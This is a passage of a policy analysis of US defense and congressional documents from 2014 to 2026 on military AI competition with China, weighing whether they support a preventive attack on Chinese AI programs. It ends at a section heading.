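On November 15, 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced that the Pentagon would develop a third offset strategy. An offset strategy is a plan to cancel a rival's military strengths with a technology or way of fighting that the rival lacks. In the 1950s the United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet army's greater numbers. From the 1970s, after the Soviet nuclear arsenal had caught up, the United States turned to guided weapons and stealth aircraft. In an article for Defense One (2014), Hagel explained his worry that Russia and China were now buying weapons "tailored to blunt our military's technological and operational edge".

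Defense Secretary Hagel hoped for breakthroughs in robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and advanced manufacturing, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014). His deputy, Robert Work, a retired Marine colonel who had run CNAS, later put AI at the center of the initiative. Work's interest in China was older than his interest in AI. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) traces some of his thinking to Pentagon-backed wargames of the late 1990s, which tested new weapons against a fictional enemy modeled on a rising China.

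Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, illustrated AI's role in battle with a salvo of seven missiles fired at a group of ships. One missile flies high and observes how the ships defend themselves. If it detects something new, it reports back over a network, a learning machine works out a response, and a human commander changes the software of the next seven missiles before launching them. AI of this kind makes each salvo better than the last, but it is far from a weapon that would decide a war by itself.

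The evidence that AI was ready for such work was thin. The Defense Science Board, a panel of experts that advises the Pentagon, was studying autonomy at the time. In November 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, Work reported the members' unanimous view as "we can't prove it, but we believe we are at an inflection point". He repeated the caveat in December but left it out the following April, when *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy* records him telling an audience in Brussels that the board's experts said AI had turned the corner. The experts proved right about AI's progress, but a listener in Brussels would have mistaken their belief for a finding.

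Work said each time that the purpose was deterrence. "This is all about deterrence," he told CNAS in December 2015, by which he meant deterrence by denial, or discouraging an attack by convincing the enemy that it would fail. He wanted to keep up military contacts with China so that the two countries never fought. In Brussels he argued that a shrinking American lead would weaken deterrence and make crises less stable. None of this involved attacking China's own AI research. Work did say that he planned around rivals' capabilities rather than their intentions. That is close to the worst-case method that Sagan describes, and it left open whether China would use a lead in AI against the United States.

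Work also warned that any American advantage would be short-lived. The government had controlled the research behind stealth aircraft, but companies were driving AI, so everyone would be able to get it. He also worried, Breaking Defense reported, that rivals with looser ethics might use the same technology in ways that Americans would not. In October 2016 he told a Washington audience that "we may only have an advantage of five years", according to USNI News. If AI spreads that fast, a Chinese lead would be short-lived as well, and a president would have less reason to use force to prevent it.

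Some critics thought the whole strategy was wishful. Ten days after Hagel's speech, Carafano (2014) called it a "fairy dust" strategy in *The Third Offset*, an article for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Gentile and colleagues note that nobody can prove the two earlier offsets would have worked, because the Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe. They also show that Work's team used a simplified history of those offsets to win people over. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a former second-ranking US intelligence official who worked with him on the strategy, told them in 2019 that Work wanted to inspire people, and they conclude that this "myth" helped him do it.

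Work needed help because the White House resisted describing China as a potential adversary until the end of Obama's presidency. In Small Wars Journal's *Interview with Greg Grant* (2025), Grant, Work's former assistant, recalls that a separate Pentagon presentation, the Overmatch Brief, alarmed senators with pictures of Chinese missile ranges around Taiwan. He says it contained nothing fundamentally new and was effective because of how it looked. The missiles were real, so the brief was not deceptive, but it shows that official alarm can rise sharply without new intelligence when someone finds a better way to present known facts.

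### From offsetting China to fearing a Chinese offset

Work left the Pentagon in 2017 and returned to CNAS. In a June 2018 interview with Defense & Aerospace Report, *CNAS' Work on China's Strategy to Offset US Military Advantages*, he reversed his own idea, saying he had begun to ask whether China was offsetting the United States. He suggested that Americans should perhaps be more alarmist and "run like you're losing", although he did not think they were behind yet.

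A year earlier, China had published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Work said Beijing reasoned that the United States had been first with guided weapons and had benefited from that lead for 20 years, and that China wanted to do the same with AI. He had told Americans not to count on a lasting advantage, but now suggested that China might win one. Both claims can be true only if AI would spread more slowly from China than from the United States, perhaps because China keeps more of its research secret, and that would need a separate argument.

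In *China's Competitive Strategy* (2019), an October interview with a US Air Force journal, Work's advice was to "always assume you are losing the race". He thought China had already roughly caught up in computer vision, machine learning and language processing, but he could not say who was ahead in military uses. Satellites could count Soviet forces during the Cold War, he said, but AI inside weapons and command systems stays hidden until someone uses it.

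That rule is sensible for training troops, who lose little by preparing for a stronger enemy than they meet, but it would be dangerous for a president weighing an attack. A president who followed it in the simple test would assign a high value to p, the chance that the rival succeeds soon, whatever the intelligence showed.

Work himself did not draw aggressive conclusions. He believed that guided missiles give each side strong reasons to fire first, but he expected China to be the one to do it and found it hard to imagine a surprise American strike, even when tensions were high. He therefore thought American forces should prepare to survive a first strike. He was also skeptical of international rules for AI, because neither side could verify that the other was following them. He insisted that the Pentagon neither wanted nor was pursuing weapons with general AI, by which he meant machines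 that set their own goals.

Work and Grant developed the fear of a Chinese offset in CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019). They describe a Chinese strategy in three phases, in which China competes first from technological inferiority, then from rough parity and finally from superiority. China's methods, in their account, are:

- industrial espionage, to copy American weapons quickly;
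- attacks on the networks that connect American sensors, commanders and weapons;
- long-range missiles that can strike effectively first;
- secret weapons that China would reveal only in a war;
- world leadership in AI, which China would then turn to military use.

The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?* (2019) describes these arguments as familiar to anyone who had followed the Chinese military, but notes that they recast the Third Offset as a way to disrupt a strategy China had begun earlier.

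Work and Grant concede that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims this way. They infer the strategy from what China has bought and built since the mid-1990s, and ask readers to at least consider that it may exist. The inference is fairly strong for missiles, which China had been accumulating for two decades, but weaker for AI, because Work had said only months earlier that nobody could tell who was ahead.

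The documents also describe a smaller danger than the one that worries people about AGI. In the last phase, China would push American forces back to the second island chain, which runs through Guam, or beyond it. That would be terrible for Taiwan and would end American dominance in the western Pacific, but it would not put the United States itself at China's mercy. In the simple test, this means a smaller L, the loss that an attack is supposed to prevent, while attacking a nuclear-armed China would be as dangerous as ever.

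### The 2018 strategies

Defense Secretary James Mattis published a summary of his National Defense Strategy in January 2018. Gentile and colleagues treat the strategy as the Third Offset's main success because it made official what had been a minority view. Mattis made competition between states, rather than terrorism, the Pentagon's top concern. He wrote that China wanted to dominate its region in the near term and later displace the United States as the leading world power. That comes close to saying that China would use a lead in AI against American interests.

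Mattis, however, disagreed with the reasoning Work attributed to Beijing about the value of being first. Success, he wrote, "no longer goes to the country that develops a new technology first" but to the country that integrates it better and adapts its way of fighting. If he was right, a breakthrough in a Chinese laboratory would not yet give China a military advantage, and the United States would have time to respond while the Chinese army learned to use it. Mattis's most far-reaching stated objective was a military relationship with China based on transparency and non-aggression. Work pointed out that year that neither Mattis's strategy nor the White House's National Security Strategy called China an enemy, and he took this as a signal that the government did not consider war inevitable. This matters because, in Burdette and Demelash's framework, a belief that conflict is inevitable is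 one of the main reasons to attack early.

The Pentagon's first AI strategy, summarized publicly in February 2019, had a more anxious tone. Officials warned that Chinese and Russian investment in military AI could erode American advantages and destabilize the international order, and that failing to adopt AI would leave American forces with obsolete systems. The remedies were almost all domestic. The Pentagon would build up its new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, work more closely with technology companies and train its staff. It also promised to argue for international guidelines on military AI.

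The Pentagon's cyber strategy of September 2018 came closer to endorsing sabotage than its other documents that year. It announced that the Pentagon would "defend forward", which meant disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, even in peacetime, and that source might well be a server in China. But the policy was aimed at hackers. To apply it to a laboratory that is training a model, an official would have to argue that the model was itself a cyber weapon. That argument would have sounded odd in 2018, but it sounds less odd after the tests of Kimi K3.

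### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Work was vice chairman. Other members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which sell computing services to the government. The commission's final report, delivered in March 2021, runs to more than 700 pages and is the fullest official account of AI competition from these years.

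The 2021 Final Report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence said that the United States was unprepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI, and that China could overtake it as the world's AI leader within ten years if trends continued. The report urged the government to win the competition and called facing an AI-equipped enemy without AI "an invitation to disaster." It recommended doubling nondefense federal spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and staying at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, partly through export controls.

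The same commissioners feared that AI could start a war that neither country wanted, for example if automated systems reacted to each other faster than people could intervene. They proposed that Washington:

- declare that only human beings may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and ask Russia and China to declare the same;
- hold regular talks with China about how AI might make a crisis less stable;
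- pay for research into ways of verifying future agreements on AI weapons.

The commission opposed a treaty to ban autonomous weapons because it saw no way to verify one and did not expect Russia and China to comply. Robert Work had raised the problem of verification in 2018 but had mostly not pursued a solution. The commission wanted to fund efforts to solve it.

The race language is only part of the report. The commissioners thought that China was close, that it would use AI for repression and coercion, and that falling behind would be disastrous, so they recommended spending, export controls, military adoption of AI and talks. They did not recommend attacking Chinese AI programs or examine whether such an attack could succeed.

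One of their proposals became policy fairly soon, when the Pentagon committed in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### From the 2022 strategy to the 2024 memorandum

In the National Defense Strategy released with that nuclear review, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called China the "pacing challenge", the Pentagon's term for the rival against which it measures its plans. He accused Beijing of trying to refashion Asia and the international system to suit its authoritarian preferences. He also wrote that conflict with China was "neither inevitable nor desirable".

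AI hardly features in Austin's strategy, which came out a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Where commercial demand was already driving a technology, as it was with AI, Austin was content for the Pentagon to be a "fast follower" that adopted what companies had built. Work had used nearly the same words in 2015 for the rivals he expected to chase the United States. The difference is partly that Austin had American companies in mind, while Work was thinking of foreign armies. Even so, Austin's calm treatment of AI suggests that he did not expect a sudden and decisive breakthrough.

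In August 2023 Austin's deputy, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. It was meant to counter what Hicks called China's biggest advantage, its mass of ships, missiles and people, and did not depend on any estimate of Chinese AI. Replicator was in effect a small offset strategy, again meant to deter. Hicks wanted China's leaders to wake up every morning, consider the risks of aggression and conclude that "today is not the day". By the August 2025 deadline the Pentagon had reportedly fielded hundreds of drones rather than thousands, which lends some support to Mattis's view that adopting a technology is harder than inventing it.

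President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI was the first of these documents to focus on the most advanced general-purpose models. Biden wrote that the United States had a head start but that competitors were working hard to catch up and might soon outspend American developers. He told the intelligence agencies to prioritize protecting American AI companies from foreign spies, and he had government experts test new models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. He also directed officials to seek international agreement on safe uses of AI. In a speech the same day, Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, cautioned that even with the best models, the United States could lose its advantage to a competitor that put AI to use faster.

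The table gives a reading of how each document, or group of documents, treats three of the five beliefs behind a preventive attack.

| Document | China is close | A lead would be decisive | China would use it against the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Offset speeches, 2014–2016 | Yes for missiles, less clear for AI | No, any advantage would be short | Left open |
| Work's interviews and report with Grant, 2018–2019 | Yes, or assume so | Perhaps, in the western Pacific | Yes |
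| National Defense Strategy, 2018 | Gaining on the United States | No, integration counts for more | Yes |
| AI strategy, 2018 | Gaining on the United States | Partly | Yes |
| AI commission, 2021 | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| National Defense Strategy, 2022 | Not discussed for AI | Not discussed | Yes, of Chinese power in general |
| Replicator, 2023 | Not discussed for AI | Not discussed | Yes, of Chinese forces in general |
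| National security memorandum, 2024 | Catching up | Partly | Yes |

The remaining two beliefs need no columns because the documents don't differ on them. No document considers whether an attack on a Chinese AI program would work with tolerable consequences. All of them rely on milder measures, so the Pentagon presumably thought these could be enough. This fits the organizational theories only in part. The Pentagon's readiness to assume that China is close looks like worst-case planning, but the documents show little of the faith in offense that Posen and Van Evera would expect.

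Most of these documents also date from before many officials took AGI seriously, so they are better evidence of how the Pentagon thinks about a rival that catches up over ten years than of how it would react to one that seemed about to leap ahead in six months.

### The dispute over the phrase "arms race"

By 2019 journalists and politicians were routinely calling this an AI arms race. Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics, objected in *The frame problem* (2019) that AI is a broad set of techniques with mostly civilian uses. A country can't stockpile it like missiles, and no single number measures which country has more. Roff also worried that the phrase could create the hostility it describes, because a government that thinks it is in an arms race will treat a rival's ordinary research as a threat.

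Paul Scharre of CNAS, who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, made a related argument in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scholars usually reserve the term "arms race" for rivals whose arms spending grows unusually fast because of each other. Military spending on AI was far below that level, at less than 1 percent of the defense budget in the United States. Scharre compared AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which changed warfare without becoming the object of an arms race. He still thought the competition dangerous, because a military that fears falling behind may deploy systems before testing them properly.

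Others have defended the phrase. As early as 2016, Edward Geist argued in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* that the race was decades old, because armed forces had funded AI research since the Cold War, and that governments should admit this and concentrate on managing it. The AI commission took a middle position, writing freely of a race for AI supremacy but warning that it was unlike the race to the moon because AI is many technologies at once.

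Scharre seems to be right about the period he was describing. The word "race" has become more apt since then, because a handful of companies now compete to train the most capable general models and analysts measure the gap between them in months. But this race need not have a finish line. People who believe in a decisive breakthrough assume that it does, and stopping a rival just short of the line makes sense only if they are right. If AI is more like electricity, there is no decisive moment. The distinction matters because the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 returned to race language, more forcefully than any of its predecessors.

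### Budgets and secret plans

Officials write strategies partly to get money. Hagel announced his initiative while facing automatic spending cuts that he put at almost $1 trillion over ten years, and he expected the initiative's effect on the budget to grow, as AIP reported. Brookings' *Technology and the "Third Offset" foster innovation* dates the strategy's official launch to a budget request. Work told CNAS to expect $12 billion to $15 billion for wargames, experiments and demonstrations in the 2017 budget. After that speech, General Mark Milley, the Army's chief of staff, told the audience that the Army had enough technologies and ideas and that "the problem is money," according to Breaking Defense. The need for money gives officials more reason to raise alarm about China than to call for a strike.

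Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to interpreting these documents. The Pentagon keeps its war plans classified, and its public strategies leave a lot out. Mattis released only a summary of his strategy. Austin sent Congress a classified version of his in March 2022, seven months before releasing a public one. Biden's memorandum has a classified annex that partly covers countering adversaries' use of AI.

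In his December 2015 speech, Robert Work explained why the Pentagon kept some capabilities secret. His rule was to "reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage", and he wanted competitors to wonder what was "behind the black curtain". Under that rule, officials would publicize a weapon that might discourage China from attacking Taiwan, but they would hide a way into the computers of a Chinese AI laboratory, since China could close it as soon as it knew. Their public silence about sabotage would therefore not show whether they had prepared for it.

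## Pentagon and congressional documents of 2025 and 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Pentagon's current AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), on January 9, 2026. In the six-page memorandum to senior officials and commanders, he described military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future" in which speed wins, and told his staff to approach questions of risk "as if we were at war". The public text never names China or any other rival. The National Defense Strategy that Hegseth signed two weeks later discusses China at length but hardly mentions AI. Anyone using these two documents to justify coercion against Chinese AI would have to make the connection between China and AI themselves.

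### The January 2026 AI strategy

Despite its urgent tone, the memorandum gives little support to the belief that one breakthrough would settle the AI race, which it describes as lasting for the foreseeable future. Hegseth says the decisive factors are how quickly the military adopts and updates AI. Mattis made much the same argument in 2018, when he wrote that success goes to the country that integrates a technology best.

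Most of Hegseth's orders concern the Pentagon's own procedures:

- The military should have new commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release.
- Every part of the department must list its data within 30 days, and an office that refuses a request for data has seven days to justify itself.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not set by law.
- Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use" of the product.
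- Seven "pace-setting projects" must each give a first demonstration within six months.

Slow adoption by the Pentagon could cancel the US lead in AI even without a Chinese breakthrough. Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. With that gap, if the Chinese army adopted each new Chinese model at once and the Pentagon took a year to adopt each American one, Chinese troops would be five months ahead. If the Pentagon took one month, American troops would be six months ahead.

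Hegseth's most warlike phrases look milder in context. His order to think as if at war appears in a paragraph about data sharing, security approvals, testing, contracts and hiring. The phrase "AI arms race" introduces an instruction to buy software with interchangeable parts.

In his most quoted sentence, Hegseth tells staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to do what its makers intend, and most readers will take the sentence that way. Pentagon officials also use the word for agreement between offices, and Hegseth writes elsewhere in the memorandum of policies that align with one another. The sentence could mean that staff should deploy AI that is not fully reliable, or that they should act before every office has agreed.

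In RAND's model of the race, a country can accelerate by spending less on safety, which risks harm, c, to both countries. If Hegseth meant unreliable AI, his sentence implies that c is small compared with the harm of falling behind. That may be right for a chatbot that drafts memos, but it is much less obviously right for Agent Network, one of the seven projects, which covers everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps that end in destroying a target. The memorandum applies the same rule to both. It also lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles to remove. Scharre warned of this danger when he wrote that militaries afraid of losing might deploy systems too early. Because the memorandum is public, Chinese planners can read that the Pentagon has chosen speed, which gives them a reason to hurry too in the version of RAND's model where each country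 does best by copying the other.

Work had said that the Third Offset was all about deterrence. Hegseth uses the word once, to describe Project Grant, an intelligence project meant to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This could mean software that monitors how a rival reacts to American exercises and suggests which ones impress the rival, or a program of constant harassment in cyberspace. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* announced the project in the same words, without further explanation.

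Other projects have a more plainly military purpose. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence about foreign technology into weapons "in hours not years". Ender's Foundry will build combat simulations. Its name presumably comes from Orson Scott Card's 1985 novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy thinks he is playing a war simulation but is really destroying an alien species. His commanders launched the war to prevent another invasion. The name is unfortunate, but it is weak evidence of anyone's intentions.

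Hegseth also ordered faster work on "special initiatives" in classified annexes, at least one of which accompanied the memorandum. Any Pentagon plans to sabotage foreign AI programs would more likely be in such an annex than in the public text.

### The 2026 National Defense Strategy

The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) has a very different tone. On January 9, Hegseth wrote of "military AI dominance", but on January 23 he wrote that the American goal was "not to dominate China", nor to strangle or humiliate it. The statements are compatible, since a country can want the best military AI without wanting to rule its rival, but a Chinese official might find it hard to believe both.

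The strategy promises a "strong denial defense" along the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan to the Malay Peninsula, so that any Chinese aggression there would fail. It also promises wider contacts with the Chinese military to prevent accidents and calm crises. Hegseth wrote that a "decent peace" acceptable to China was possible without regime change or an existential struggle. By Burdette and Demelash's reasoning, that belief makes an early attack less tempting.

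The loss the strategy warns of is also limited. Hegseth argued that if China dominated the Indo-Pacific, it could in effect veto American access to the world's most important markets. That would be serious, but much less so than the helplessness some writers fear if a rival develops AGI. The strategy mentions AI only as an example of the new technology that arms manufacturers should adopt.

The mild language may be partly due to trade. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that internal debates about China reportedly delayed both this strategy and the White House's National Security Strategy while trade talks continued. A policy kept mild for the sake of trade talks could become harsher if they failed. Another CSIS analysis, *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*,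 finds that the Pentagon discusses China in notably different terms than it did under earlier administrations, but has not retreated from deterring it.

The strategy's discussion of Iran comes closest to the belief that a preventive attack works. Hegseth wrote that American forces had acted "flawlessly" in June 2025 and "obliterated Iran's nuclear program". Two paragraphs later, he warned that Iran's leaders might try again to get a nuclear weapon. The two passages are consistent only if the strike delayed Iran's pursuit of a weapon. In the simple test, s, the share of the danger an attack removes, therefore depends on how quickly the target can rebuild, which the strategy does not estimate.

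Hegseth also promised the president the ability to launch "decisive operations against targets anywhere", directly from the United States if necessary. He did not connect this ability to Chinese laboratories, and it would be useful in many kinds of war. The Stimson Center, another think tank, sees a gap between the administration's words and its actions, citing the threats of military action against Greenland and a proposed defense budget of $1.5 trillion. A president looking for options may care more about being able to reach any target than about the promise not to humiliate China.

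### The Pentagon's December 2025 report on Chinese military power

Each year the Pentagon sends Congress an unclassified report on China's armed forces. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the edition of December 23, 2025, deals mostly with events in 2024.

According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), Pentagon officials wrote that Chinese progress on large language models in 2024 had "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American models. The passage neither qualifies this claim nor gives a figure for the gap. The officials thought such models useful for writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda. When the report came out, its information on Chinese AI was about a year old, and most estimates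 of how far Chinese models trail American ones are shorter than that.

The officials were more cautious about military use. They wrote that China's system for sharing civilian research with the armed forces gives the army "an opportunity" to build recent commercial breakthroughs into its weapons and command systems. That wording leaves open how much the army has done. They were more confident about wargames, writing that the army is "almost certainly" working to improve them with AI.

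On the American intelligence agencies' standard scale, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95 percent, while "probably" can mean as little as 55 percent. If the report follows that scale, the difference is large but easy to miss in a quick reading. Even near certainty that an army is working on something is little evidence that it will succeed. Similarly, in their threat assessment of March 2025, the intelligence agencies were almost certain that Beijing had a strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030, which is a judgment about its ambitions.

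Chinese military writers expect the next revolution in warfare to come when armies become "intelligentized", with AI built into the whole force. According to *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* (Morgan, 2025), the Pentagon's analysts judged that China was still developing the ideas and equipment for this. They also reported that DeepSeek and Huawei had stockpiled chips before American export controls took effect, and that Chinese AI companies used shell companies to get around the controls. AI was the third of Morgan's five findings, after aircraft carriers and nuclear forces. It was not the report's main news even for the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, whose *China's Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025) also turned to aircraft carriers first.

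The cyber chapter describes what China could already do without a breakthrough. Chinese hackers had gained access to American infrastructure in a campaign known as Volt Typhoon. The officials wrote that China could, at a minimum, cause local and temporary disruptions lasting days to weeks, for example by shutting a natural gas pipeline. They expected Beijing to use such attacks to keep the United States out of a war, most likely over Taiwan. A better AI model might make the disruptions wider or longer, but the report does not estimate by how much, so it leaves unclear how much a Chinese lead would add to the threat.

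The report's most important evidence about a preventive attack concerns China's nuclear weapons. China had a little over 600 warheads at the end of 2024 and was on course for more than 1,000 by 2030. Its satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three or four minutes. China has probably loaded more than 100 missile silos, as part of a force meant to fire before incoming warheads land. According to the report, Beijing probably wants its nuclear weapons to deter conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones, which raises the risk of unintended escalation.

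In the simple test, all of this raises C, the cost of attacking. A conventional strike on a data center in China would be the kind of attack that Beijing's nuclear forces may now be meant to deter. The report does not discuss such a strike, so it does not draw this conclusion. An adviser who briefed the president only on the passages about language models would leave out the report's best reasons for caution.

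The report is less encouraging about talks. China suspended its arms control consultations with the United States in April 2024, and the officials saw "no appetite" in Beijing for broader ones, although China had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This could be cited to argue that only force would work, but the evidence concerns nuclear arms. China has far fewer of these than the United States and may not want to lock in that disadvantage. Beijing might be more willing to talk about AI, where the two countries are closer.

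Like the defense strategy, the report combines alarm with reassurance. The preface, reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *Report to Congress on Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic* (2025), describes relations with China as stronger than they have been in many years. It also denies any wish to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate" China, and Hegseth used almost the same wording about a month later. The executive summary, however, describes a military buildup that has left the American homeland "increasingly vulnerable" and a Chinese army that expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Political appointees probably wrote the preface, while the warnings continue what the Pentagon has told Congress for years. If so, the warnings are more likely to outlast the current administration.

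### What Congress has ordered and what two chairmen have proposed

Congress has asked about AGI more directly than Hegseth has. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The committee must forecast the development of AI more advanced than any that now exists, including AGI, and track rivals' work in the field. It must also work out how the Pentagon would adopt such systems and keep people able to override them. Its report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027.

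Hegseth's memorandum, signed about three weeks after the act became law, mentions neither the committee nor AGI. He told the department to deploy the newest models in 30 days, while Congress wanted senior officials to think several generations ahead. Both are reasonable, but people busy with deployment may neglect long-term planning.

The committee could improve the advice a president gets, because it combines forecasts of AI with judgments about what armed forces could do with it. It could also make that advice more lopsided. A body that tracks rivals will naturally estimate p, the chance that China succeeds soon. To estimate d, the chance that success would be decisive and that China would use it against the United States, the committee would also have to examine how fast the Chinese army could use AGI, what American defenses would still stop, and whether Chinese or American nuclear forces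 would lose their value. If it leaves those questions out, the president may receive a precise date for AGI but only a vague idea of its consequences.

A November 2026 report by two House Republicans, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, is about AI that already exists. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarizes their evidence that the Chinese military uses commercial models. Procurement records show that it sought servers that could run DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. The military also wanted AI for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" in cyber ranges, which are practice networks for hackers. Other uses were routine, such as generating medical records.

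The chairmen also reported that people linked to a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, most recently in August. What they discussed is not public. They may have been arranging a joint project, or they may have been looking to buy software, as American officers do when they visit OpenAI or Google.

This evidence is stronger than the December report's remark about an "opportunity" because it shows the military trying to buy particular models for particular jobs, though it does not show how well those models work. Kimi K3's mixed results in American and British cyber tests suggest that a Chinese model can be useful for training hackers even if it is much less capable than the best American models.

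Moolenaar and Garbarino drew a defensive conclusion. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and critical infrastructure, and they want a standard that lets buyers see which model a product uses.

Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's weaken the case for sabotage. Once a developer has released a model, thousands of people have copies, many of them in the United States. Destroying the laboratory and its servers would not take the model away from the Chinese army, though it might delay the laboratory's next model. To stop a release, an attack would have to come beforehand, when outsiders know least about what the model can do.

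### How the documents treat the five beliefs

The table includes all five beliefs because, unlike the strategies of 2014 to 2024, these documents differ slightly on whether an attack would work.

| Document | China is close | A lead would be decisive | China would use it against the United States | An attack would work at bearable cost | Nothing milder would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, January 2026 | China not named | Fast adoption would be, not a single breakthrough | Assumed of unnamed adversaries | Not in the public text | No, relies on faster adoption |
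| National Defense Strategy, January 2026 | Not discussed for AI | Not discussed | Possible, but peace is achievable | Claimed for Iran, not discussed for China | No, relies on deterrence and talks |
| Report on Chinese military power, December 2025 | Yes, the gap has narrowed | Treats AI as one useful tool among many | Yes, especially in a war over Taiwan | Not discussed, but the nuclear pages suggest a high cost | No, relies on deterrence and military contacts |
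| Act creating the steering committee, December 2025 | Asks for an assessment | Left to the committee | Left to the committee | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| House chairmen's report, November 2026 | Military use is growing | Not discussed | Yes, through cyberattacks | Not discussed | No, relies on restrictions at home |

Denying chips to China is a coercive option that the government had already adopted, and the Commerce Department had tightened the restrictions the day before the chairmen's report appeared. The documents contain no argument for escalating to sabotage or a strike.

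### Whether the language of dominance is aimed at China

Hegseth could be talking about dominance to prepare the Pentagon and the public for coercion against a rival that threatens the American lead, or to frighten a slow bureaucracy into changing. If he is preparing for coercion, the orders should contain instructions to study foreign AI programs, find their weak points and develop options against them. If he is trying to change the bureaucracy, they should contain deadlines, waivers and threats to people who get in the way.

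The public orders are nearly all bureaucratic, and so was the speech Hegseth gave to launch them on January 12 at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. According to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the speech criticized officials who block new technology. Hegseth promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", announced a "barrier removal SWAT team" and called data hoarding a national security risk. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide to the AI memorandum and two others issued the same day, explains to defense contractors what the changes mean for their business.

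Asianet Newsable's *US to become AI-first warfighting force to ensure military lead* quotes Hegseth as saying in the speech that the Pentagon was "done running a peacetime science fair" while its adversaries were running "a wartime arms race". He used the adversaries as a reason to hurry, much as the Overmatch Brief used Chinese missile ranges. He offered no evidence about their AI and proposed nothing to slow it down.

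This Pentagon also uses martial language routinely. The AI memorandum uses the slogan about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" to introduce a section on responsible AI, and the defense strategy uses it about foreign policy. When the Department of the Air Force released its own AI strategy in April, Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* referred to dominance "from the boardroom to the battlefield". Such broad use makes the word "dominance" weak evidence of a plan to attack anyone.

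The memorandum's demand for "any lawful use" led to its best-known conflict. In February 2026 the Pentagon had a public dispute with Anthropic, an American company that refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

The bureaucratic explanation therefore accounts for more of the public material. It can't account for the contents of the classified annexes, and Project Grant's "dynamic pressure" would suit a policy of coercion well. Faster adoption would also give a president better tools for sabotage, whatever Hegseth intended when he ordered it. The weapons developed quickly under Open Arsenal could include code that disables a foreign data center.

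Language aimed at the bureaucracy may still affect decisions in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a National Defense University paper by Annett and Giordano, describes the AI push as a change in who has the authority to make decisions. Staff who have heard for years that delay is the greater risk may apply that rule in a briefing on Chinese AGI, where waiting a month for better intelligence could be the wisest course. Sagan's theory would predict this kind of habit, but there is no direct evidence yet that the memorandum has had such an effect.

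Foreign readers are a more immediate problem. Hegseth may have been addressing a procurement office, but Chinese analysts also read the memorandum and know it has a secret annex. If they plan for the worst case, as Work recommended Americans do, they will assume the annex is about China.

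## What senior officers have said in speeches and testimony

A president who feared a Chinese breakthrough would hear from senior officers as well as political appointees like Hegseth. In public, the officers have mostly sounded calmer than Hegseth, his civilian colleagues and several senators. They say that China is gaining on the United States in AI and that losing the lead would mean American deaths in a war. They ask for money, faster procurement and more drones. None of the chairmen and commanders who have said the most about Chinese AI appears to have publicly proposed stopping it by force.

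### Warnings before 2025

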